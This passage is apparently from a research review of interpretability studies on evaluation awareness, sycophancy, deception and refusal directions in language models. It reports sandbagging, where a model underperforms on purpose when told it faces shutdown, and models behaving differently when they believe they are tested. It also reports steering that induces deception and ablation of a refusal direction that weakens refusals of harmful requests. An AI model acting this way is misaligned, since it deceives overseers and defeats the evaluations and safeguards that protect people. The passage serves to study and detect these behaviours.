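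Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a mix of synthetic test questions and real user requests. They used the same dataset to choose the best of 80 layers, where the probe's AUROC was 0.816. A random direction at that layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

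One of their own results makes this doubtful. Another probe, trained on true-or-false questions about facts unrelated to evaluation, scored 0.795 on the same test. The test set is also easy to separate without a language model. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier that only counts words, and it had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choices" and "would" marked the test questions, while "write" and "me" marked the users' requests. Comparing the two scores isn't fair, because this classifier learned from the labels and the probe didn't, but the result does show that a direction can score well on this dataset by tracking the style of the question.

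Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether Llama's behaviour depends on the direction. When they told the model that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas telling the model in a few sentences that it was now deployed recovered 83%. They suggest that Llama doesn't use this representation when it underperforms on purpose.

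### Changing only the framing

To build such a direction, researchers must choose wordings for "you are being evaluated" and "you are not". Noël tested how much that choice matters. He wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, which make 36 pairs, and put the same task text after each framing. Each pair gives one difference-in-means direction per model. A model's score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, again on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

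Three of the pairs share an evaluation framing, in which an oversight team monitors a supervised trial. Only the deployment framing differs. For four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, measured in billions of parameters, Noël reports these scores:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
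| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that larger models are more aware of being tested if they used only the first framing, and less aware if they used only the third. Published results conflict in the same way, with Chaudhary and colleagues finding a positive relationship with size and Manek a negative one. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15, and both published values lie within the range of these correlations.

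Correlations based on four models are normally too noisy to interpret, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves and calculated each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so the differences between slopes come largely from the framings and would recur with new prompts of the same kind. Positive and negative slopes also both appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

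Noël then measured how much of the variation in scores belongs to the models. The method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological testing, where a person's mark may depend on the examiner and the questions as well as on the person. It treats a score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + framing + test items + interactions + residual.

The model term is the difference between a model's average, over all framings and items, and the overall mean. Model and framing interact when a change of framing affects some models differently from others. In the table above, the 7B model scores 0.047 higher than the 0.5B model in the first row, 0.028 lower in the second and 0.054 lower in the third. The average difference is only −0.012, so most of the apparent difference between the two models is interaction.

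In the full design for Qwen2.5, the model term accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between framing and model was 13.4 times as large as the one between test items and model. This determines which additional data would help. With k framings and n sets of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×framing / k + V_model×items / n + V_residual / kn),

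where each V is the variance of one term. The usual design, with one framing, had a reliability of 0.018, while researchers often ask for 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because more items don't shrink the interaction with framing. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models really differed as much as published scores suggest.

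The figures depend on the models. The model term's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The framing variance also depends on the particular wordings Noël wrote. But in all three families, the choice of framing changed the comparison between models more than the choice of test items did.

In a further control, Noël measured how high a meaningless direction can score by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of examples that Manek had released. The swapping removes any consistent difference between evaluation and deployment from the direction, yet the scores were still 70% to 116% of the published ones. Taking the best of dozens of layers gives even an arbitrary direction many chances to separate two sets of prompts that differ so much in style. Nguyen and colleagues applied their random control only at the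 layer they had already selected, so it didn't have those extra chances.

Noël limits the conclusion to the estimator. An unstable measurement of evaluation awareness doesn't show that models fail to represent being tested, and the experiment didn't test whether they do. The correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues had reported between evaluation awareness and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer, but Noël couldn't run the swapped-label control on their models.

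### Separating format from context

Benchmark prompts differ from chats in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by adding user requests in benchmark format and benchmark prompts in chat format. For the first group, a language model rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The second group consists of the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. Devbunova trained two logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary probe using only benchmark questions and user requests of matched lengths, and a paired probe using all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

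| Prompts | Label | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

If the four groups were equally large, the ordinary probe would be right 51% of the time, about chance. It had learned to recognise the template. When the user requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone, without the template, the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluation.

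Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. A simpler explanation is that the probe recognised each group, since the test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts. The probe classified all the opening lines from MuTual as evaluation, though they give a reader little reason to suspect a test. A better test would leave one group's source out of training. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers use these collections of harmful requests to test safety. Nguyen and colleagues' probe, on a larger Llama model, had classified 81% of one set of deception tests and 100% of another as evaluation.

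Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's data in a study of 37 open models. They first asked the models directly whether chat transcripts came from evaluations. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the four groups of prompts, where format no longer indicates the answer, the highest AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and it classified nearly every prompt in benchmark format as an evaluation.

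These figures come from the models' answers, not from probes of their activations. They may also understate how well the models can distinguish evaluations from real use. A user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test item, so "evaluation" is a reasonable guess. Low scores on such prompts show that models rely on format, but the text may contain no better cue.

### Whether activations and behaviour agree

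Nayan and colleagues argue that the representation of evaluation survives changes that disrupt the models' answers. They trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, then tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. In one version, they required an answer in a fixed format. In another, they stated at the start that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and in a third they also added that training might change its values. The model's accuracy at classifying the prompts fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98.

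These alterations add text before or after the original prompt without changing its wording. Noël's word-counting classifier could separate the original prompts almost perfectly, so a probe that detects question style should still work on the altered prompts. The drop in the model's accuracy is also ambiguous. When told it was being tested, Gemma labelled many more prompts as tests, including real user requests. Labelling those requests as tests is wrong by the dataset's labels but sensible given what Gemma had been told. If a probe tracked the model's view of its own situation, its scores should have risen for both kinds of prompt, but AUROC can't show such a rise because it depends only on ranking. A difference-in-means probe stayed near chance on the same data, so the result also depends on the probing method.

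Steering gives somewhat better evidence that the direction matters. When Nayan and colleagues added a contrastive direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of real conversations that the model classified as evaluations rose from 67% to 83%. Subtracting the direction lowered the share to 46%. However, a random direction of the same size changed the share by 10 to 12 percentage points, so part of the effect may be unrelated to evaluation.

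Nayan and colleagues tested whether evaluation awareness is one trait by comparing six measures across the models, including the models' answers about transcripts, their answers on the format-controlled prompts and their probe scores. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that recognised evaluations in transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79). Transcript scores had almost no correlation with probe scores (−0.11).

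Unreliable measurement could produce the same pattern. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂).

If the transcript measure is perfectly reliable and the probe scores are as reliable as those in Noël's three model families, between 0.012 and 0.263, a perfect true correlation would show up as a correlation between 0.11 and 0.51. With about 34 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, so even a perfect true correlation could be missed. The lack of significant correlations is therefore weak evidence that the measures track different things.

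In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe scores with what models write, prompt by prompt. For six open models, they built directions from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, each model's direction separated prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7, though these two sources again differ in style and topic. A language model then rated how clearly each response to a MASK prompt showed awareness of being evaluated, on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses received 0.

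The rank correlation between probe and judge never exceeded 0.19. High correlations were impossible because the judge gave most responses a score of zero. If a share p of responses score above zero, even a probe that ranks all of them at the top reaches a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for the model that showed awareness most often (p = 0.061). But in most models a random direction did about as well as the probe, so there is little evidence that the probe predicts which responses will mention evaluation.

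Steering towards evaluation made models write about it more. The average judge score rose by at most about 0.2 in one model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in a third. The sentence pairs name an evaluator, so the effect could come from making evaluation a more prominent topic rather than from a belief about the situation.

The direction already separated evaluation prompts from chats in the base versions of the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the direction considerably (the cosine between the directions before and after was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model), and later stages hardly changed it (0.998 or higher).

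### A label for each conversation

All these studies lack a record of whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Asking the model would change the prompt, and models often don't mention that they recognise a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues therefore trained a model to produce such a record (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training largely removed comments about evaluation from the trained model's written reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

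When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU but only 5.0% of its answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation reduced the MMLU figure to 0.1%, and adding a statement that it was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. The questions were the same each time, so their format alone can't explain these changes. The symbol depends on how the question relates to what the model knows about the conversation, as a relational property should.

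Donnelly and colleagues then tested directions built on the original Qwen model, using activations from before the symbol appears. Directions derived from contrasting statements about evaluation and deployment had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 over four benchmarks. The best of six probes trained on the original model's written reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.661. Even that average overstates the probe's performance, because in one benchmark, whether a prompt opens with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

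Steering with a direction that did not predict the symbol still changed how often the symbol appeared. The direction came from the 16 sentence pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, and its AUROC was 0.494, about chance, on EvalAwareBench, a benchmark of evaluation cues. Steering with it at six layers raised the share of answers with the symbol on that benchmark from 11.7% to 56.4%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The model may normally use other directions to recognize a test but still respond to steering along this one. The extra fine-tuning may also have moved the relevant representation away from the directions found in the original model.

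### Several properties, a format detector or a common part

The strongest evidence that evaluation awareness is several properties comes from a single model. Donnelly and colleagues separated the original model's remarks that a question looks like a test item from its remarks that someone seems to be testing its behaviour. Their fine-tuned model wrote the symbol more often on prompts that had drawn the first kind of remark (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less often on prompts that had drawn the second (−0.09). An exam question and a suspicious scenario can both lead a model to conclude that it is being tested, but apparently through different processes. The training may have exaggerated this difference, because the researchers kept only evaluation examples on which the symbol had already appeared.

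Whether a probe learns format depends on how researchers built it. Devbunova's ordinary probe learned format because format predicted the labels in its training data. The directions in Nguyen and colleagues' and Noël's work come from pairs that contain the same question or task, so they can't learn format this way. However, they were tested on data where format alone earns a high score. Nayan and colleagues tested contrastive directions of this kind on Devbunova's format-controlled prompts, using ten Gemma models. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer, but averaged only 0.46 to 0.60 across all layers. Some of the signal may survive the control, though much of it could come from choosing the best of dozens of layers.

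The directions themselves are informative here, because comparing them requires no test set. In ten models, Noël found that two directions from the same pair of framings, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. He attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the framings share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Each direction is therefore approximately

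d = c + e + p,

where c is the common part, e depends on the evaluation framing and p on the deployment framing. If the parts are perpendicular and d has length one, these percentages are the average squared lengths of the three parts. Two directions with no framing in common then have an expected cosine of 0.273. Sharing the evaluation framing raises this to 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672, and sharing the deployment framing raises it to 0.588. Of the 630 ways to choose two of the 36 directions, 450 share no framing and 90 share each kind, so the average is

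(450 × 0.273 + 90 × 0.672 + 90 × 0.588) / 630 = 0.375,

which agrees with the measured value.

The common part, c, recurs across wordings and fits the overlapping-directions view, but any single direction is mostly specific to its wording. Averaging all 36 directions would partly cancel the specific parts. Under the same assumptions, c would then make up about 70% of the average direction's squared length.

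It is less clear what c represents. It may represent only the topic of evaluation, because every evaluation framing tells the model outright that someone is testing or monitoring it. Or it may represent the model's conclusion about its own situation, in which case it should also be active when a model works out for itself that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues' model could help decide between these possibilities, because an averaged direction that represents the conclusion should predict the symbol better than directions from single framings do.

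## Steering experiments on sycophancy, deception and refusal

Unlike probing, steering can show that a direction influences a model's behaviour. If adding a direction makes a model agree with false claims more often, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, then something along that direction influences agreement.

It doesn't follow that the model's ordinary agreement depends on that direction. Suppose later layers decide whether to agree by reading the projection on a direction u of length one, and a researcher adds αw, where w also has length one. The projection on u then changes by

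α(w · u),

which is α times the cosine between w and u. A direction with a cosine of only 0.2 to u has the same effect as u itself if the researcher pushes five times as hard. Donnelly and colleagues' work on evaluation awareness had a similar result, since steering changed the behaviour along a direction that didn't predict it.

Removing a direction is a better test than adding one of whether the model ordinarily uses it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried both on a Gemma-2 model. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each with a neutral system prompt and with three personas: one that agrees out of warmth, one that seeks approval and one that avoids conflict. For each persona, they found the eight main directions in which the model's activations differed from those in the neutral runs. Adding these directions to neutral runs recovered 98%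 of the change in behaviour for the approval-seeking persona, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. Removing them from the persona runs caused less than 7% of the disruption caused by erasing the whole layer.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model holds the information redundantly. But they removed the directions only at the last token of one layer, so later layers could still copy the information from earlier tokens. The three personas shared a dominant direction and differed in weaker ones, as the overlapping-directions view predicts.

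### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether sycophancy is one thing inside a model. In the revised version of their paper, they define the forms of sycophancy with three variables: the user's claim c, the correct answer y\* (which the model knows), and the model's response y.

| | Claim is true (c = y\*) | Claim is false (c ≠ y\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees (y = c) | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
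| Model disagrees (y ≠ c) | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement (if y = y\*) |

If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5", the agreement is sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model repeats 6, the agreement is genuine. Opening the reply with "You are brilliant" adds sycophantic praise, which can accompany either kind of agreement. To make sure that the model could answer correctly on its own, the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when asked neutrally. It also had to give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other.

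They computed difference-in-means directions for the three behaviours on nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, though the directions partly realigned after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every depth. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same progression. Its early layers distinguished agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but correctly identified only 58% of the sycophantic agreements and 49% of the genuine ones. These figures rose to 93% and 94% in the late layers.

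Steering was selective too. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, when the researchers steered along each direction.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
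| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Sycophantic agreement is a relation among the claim, the response and the model's knowledge, and the model appears to store that relation. The early layers represent only that the response matches the claim. Later layers distinguish agreement that fits the model's knowledge from agreement that contradicts it, and steering along the direction that separates the two changes the model's answers.

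The directions may represent sycophancy in a finished reply rather than a decision to write a sycophantic one. The dataset supplies the replies, and the researchers read the activations at the end of each one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the arithmetic directions had an AUROC of 0.97 at the last token but only 0.68 two tokens earlier.

### Whether a plain truth signal is enough

The sycophantic and genuine cases of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true. A model that represented agreement and truth separately, and never combined them, might produce the same results.

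Let g be +1 if the model agrees with the claim and −1 if it disagrees, and let t be +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the activation contains only these two components,

h = g a + t q,

where a and q are perpendicular and have lengths A and Q. If the four cells of the grid are equally common, the difference between the mean of one cell and the mean of the rest is

(4/3)(a − q) for sycophantic agreement and (4/3)(a + q) for genuine agreement.

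The cosine between these directions is (A² − Q²) / (A² + Q²), which is 0.99 when Q = 0.07A and 0.07 when Q = 0.93A. A truth signal that is weak in early layers and nearly as strong as the agreement signal by layer 25 would therefore produce both published cosines, even if the model never computes sycophancy.

Detection would be perfect as well. Leaving out the factor 4/3, the sycophancy direction gives these scores:

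- sycophantic agreement: A² + Q²
- genuine agreement: A² − Q²
- correct disagreement: −A² + Q²
- incorrect disagreement: −A² − Q²

Sycophantic agreement scores highest, so the AUROC is 1.0. A weighted sum can pick it out because, unlike lying in general, it requires one particular value of each component (the model agrees and the claim is false).

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behaviour and checked whether they could still detect the others. Removing the directions for either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect in early layers but not in late ones. The two-component model also predicts this, because a + q and a − q nearly coincide when Q is small and are nearly perpendicular when Q is close to A. The researchers removed only directions for their own three behaviours, not an independent truth direction, such as one trained on statements without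 a user.

Another problem with the main steering results is that one general agreement direction could produce both selective effects. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and no false ones, so genuine agreement could only fall and sycophantic agreement could only rise. Steering towards agreement in general would make the model accept false claims and leave genuine agreement at its maximum, while steering away from it would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement at zero. The result for praise is more secure, because steering along the praise direction could have changed either kind of agreement and mostly didn't.

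A harder benchmark, SycophancyEval, gives better evidence. On its questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and with true ones by 0.1. Steering towards genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points. A single agreement direction can't easily explain this difference. The effects are small, though, and they don't show whether the model stores the relation between agreement and truth or uses the two as separate inputs.

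The lower row of the grid offers a further test. If truth is a plain component, the mean for genuine agreement minus the mean for sycophantic agreement is 2q. The mean for incorrect disagreement minus the mean for correct disagreement is also 2q. If the model additionally stores whether its answer is correct, which is the product g t, along a direction p, the differences become

2q + 2p among agreeing answers and 2q − 2p among disagreeing answers.

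Comparing the two would reveal p, but this requires a dataset that includes disagreeing answers. In the sycophancy data of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), for example, the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right.", to the true and false versions of each claim, so a probe can learn the labels from the claim's truth alone.

Other studies disagree about how much of the difference reflects ordinary truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, which suggests that the model represents these lies differently from other falsehoods. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, likewise found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and known "truthful" directions. They trained probes for cases where a model abandons a correct answer. Steering worked best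 in a few middle-layer attention heads that attend strongly to the user's expressions of doubt.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports the opposite for twelve open models. The same few attention heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, whether the model is judging an isolated claim or responding to a user who wants agreement. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy rose only from 69% to 70%. When the user states an opinion with no correct answer, agreement involves the same heads but a perpendicular direction.

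This intervention is stronger evidence than a small overlap between directions, which can mislead when most dimensions hardly vary. The model's resistance to false claims therefore seems to depend on a signal it also uses for plain fact-checking. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* similarly describes sycophancy as a tension between truthfulness and compliance, and traces it to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven models. Neither result requires a further direction for "agreeing with something known to be false", and Vennemeyer and colleagues' controls don't establish one.

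### A direction for agreement in general

Researchers often build a sycophancy direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested such a direction on both sides of 25 topics. For one topic, Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play a friend in a casual chat and state whether it agreed that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. Other topics were factual, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan classified seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

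Steering away from agreement at layer 8 cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 14%, from a baseline of 96%, so the direction had captured agreement in general. Testing only false claims, which the model already rejects, would not reveal this side effect.

This isn't surprising given how Buchan built the direction: in the notation above, averaging over true and false claims cancels t and leaves −2a. Layer 8 is also an early layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of agreement in the early layers of other models. The studies are compatible if the model represents agreement in early layers and distinguishes its kinds in later ones.

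The large difference between 89% and 14% is more informative. If the model decided whether to agree from a single weighted sum, adding a fixed vector would shift that sum equally for every statement. Measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural scale for comparing such shifts, where p is the rate of agreement, sycophantic agreement fell by about 4.8 and factual agreement by about 1.6. These figures are rough because they come from averages over statements, but they suggest that later computation treats the two kinds of agreement differently.

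Buchan looked for the cause in the activations at layer 8. The main directions of variation for sycophantic and factual agreement were less similar than in random splits of the same data (0.15 versus 0.32, where 1 means identical). Yet the steering direction projected almost equally on both, so it couldn't target just one. The dissimilarity may partly reflect subject matter, since most sycophantic topics were preferences, such as tea or coffee, and the factual ones were not. Buchan suggests the relevant difference could arise while the model generates its answer, or in a few attention heads whose signal is diluted in the residual stream. If the second explanation is right, steering those heads individually should reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing factual agreement.

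The direction's effect also depended on the prompt. At half the strength, it lowered agreement with correct facts by 3% in the casual setting, but under a neutral prompt that agreement fell from 100% to 70%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a direction built in the same way lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham's probe for instructed deception also worked fairly well on spontaneous deception, where the prompt only gives the model a reason to deceive. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception transferred even better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception.

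For steering, the instructed directions were usually the better ones. A language model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompts | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
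| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Subtracting a direction reduced deception. Of the few replies that fabricated something without steering, 97% became honest when Luikham subtracted the instructed direction and 86% when Luikham subtracted the spontaneous one. Subtracting random directions made 35% of them honest, which means that many of these fabrications were unstable to begin with.

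The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where Luikham's probes could barely detect spontaneous deception. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception are almost perpendicular at that token, though they partly align in the reply. Each could still make the model deceive, so successful steering with both doesn't show that they are the same direction.

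Luikham suggests that instructed deception steers the model more strongly because it is represented more explicitly, whereas probes trained on the subtler spontaneous cases have to learn something that generalizes. A simpler explanation for the steering result is that, before the reply begins, the instructed prompts differ mainly in the instruction itself. Adding that difference may work much like telling the model to deceive, and subtracting it like telling the model to be honest. Steering would then control deception without revealing what happens inside a model that deceives unprompted.

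### Perfect detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control in Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model about real entities and invented ones, for example asking for the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The probe may have relied partly on how odd the invented names looked. But one attention head separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model seems to represent how well it knows an entity.

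Adding the difference-in-means direction for "invented" made the model refuse less often, when a sensible use of the signal would make it refuse more often. Removing a second detection direction left the predicted next token essentially unchanged.

The researchers built this second direction, and a refusal direction, from the model's output weights, which contain one vector per token. Adding a token's vector to the activation makes the model more likely to write that token. For each direction they averaged the vectors of some typical opening words and subtracted the average for others:

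| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this small but stable value as a signature of the gap. The word lists alone could produce it. Suppose the vectors for different words are perpendicular and have length one. "I" and "The" have the same sign in both directions and "It" has opposite signs, so the dot product is (1/5)(1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) = 0.05. The lengths of the directions are √(10/25) = 0.632 and √(8/16) = 0.707, which gives a cosine of

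0.05 / (0.632 × 0.707) ≈ 0.11.

The value therefore says little about how the model relates ignorance to refusal.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that a cosine can't be used to predict whether steering will work. Their two detection directions both separated the entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, although its cosine was also low. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model encloses JSON data in code-block marks, one direction from the output weights both detected and controlled it, but a difference-in-means direction for the same behaviour was almost perpendicular to it.

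They also report a partial remedy, which was to rotate the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. This raised refusals from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding inventions, such as a non-existent treaty. However, they didn't test the unrotated direction on the same questions. In a smaller trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, so the rotation may have contributed little to the increase.

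### Refusal and its several dimensions

The evidence for a single direction is strongest for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless requests was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. The sycophancy directions in Jain and colleagues' study passed only the addition test. Refusal may be easier to represent with a single direction because it is an action with a few standard wordings, whereas a lie depends on a comparison between belief and assertion.

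Even if one direction is necessary for refusal, others may also affect it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for vectors by their effect on the model's answers instead of taking a difference in means. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. The directions in these cones generally influenced refusal. Larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions.

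Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the activation's projection on r unchanged at that layer. But the removal changes the input to later layers, so what they add can have a different projection on r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between two perpendicular refusal directions. They therefore looked for directions where removing one leaves the projections on the others nearly unchanged at every layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. A search like this might find vectors that the model never normally uses, but changing only the prompt could alter the activity along at least one of them. They used the same target answers for every direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

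Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harmful requests, while others concerned incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. These values are hard to interpret, because most of the directions subtract the mean of prompts from the same harmless pool. Let x and y be the means for two kinds of refusal and z the mean for the harmless prompts, all measured from the overall average. If the three are perpendicular and equally long, then

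(x − z) · (y − z) = z · z,

and each difference has length √2 times that of z, so the cosine is 0.5. Unrelated kinds of refusal could therefore have the observed similarity.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and at the reported strength Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of each kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses. Differences between directions are hard to see when nearly every answer is a refusal, although weaker steering gave a broadly similar pattern. The wording of the refusals did differ by direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that the model isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

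The models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanizing requests after the direction for harmful requests was removed, so those refusals don't depend on that direction alone. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a cosine of 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself. Removing either direction mainly affected its own kind of refusal. The paper also separated the two kinds of prompt directly, so the distinction doesn't depend on comparing each kind with the same harmless prompts.

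*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) adds that a single direction captures 79.7% of the set of directions for refusing harmful requests across different tasks, but mistaken refusals of harmless requests need substantially more components. A single direction is therefore a good approximation for refusals of harmful requests, while the overlapping-directions view fits refusal as a whole.

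Judging that a request is harmful is also distinct from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. Activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for other accepted requests at the second. The first position therefore seems to reflect the model's judgement of harm, and the second its decision whether to refuse. In a post about the paper, the researchers acknowledge that theVSecond pattern could also arise if the model had misjudged those requests.

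The researchers used steering to test how the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

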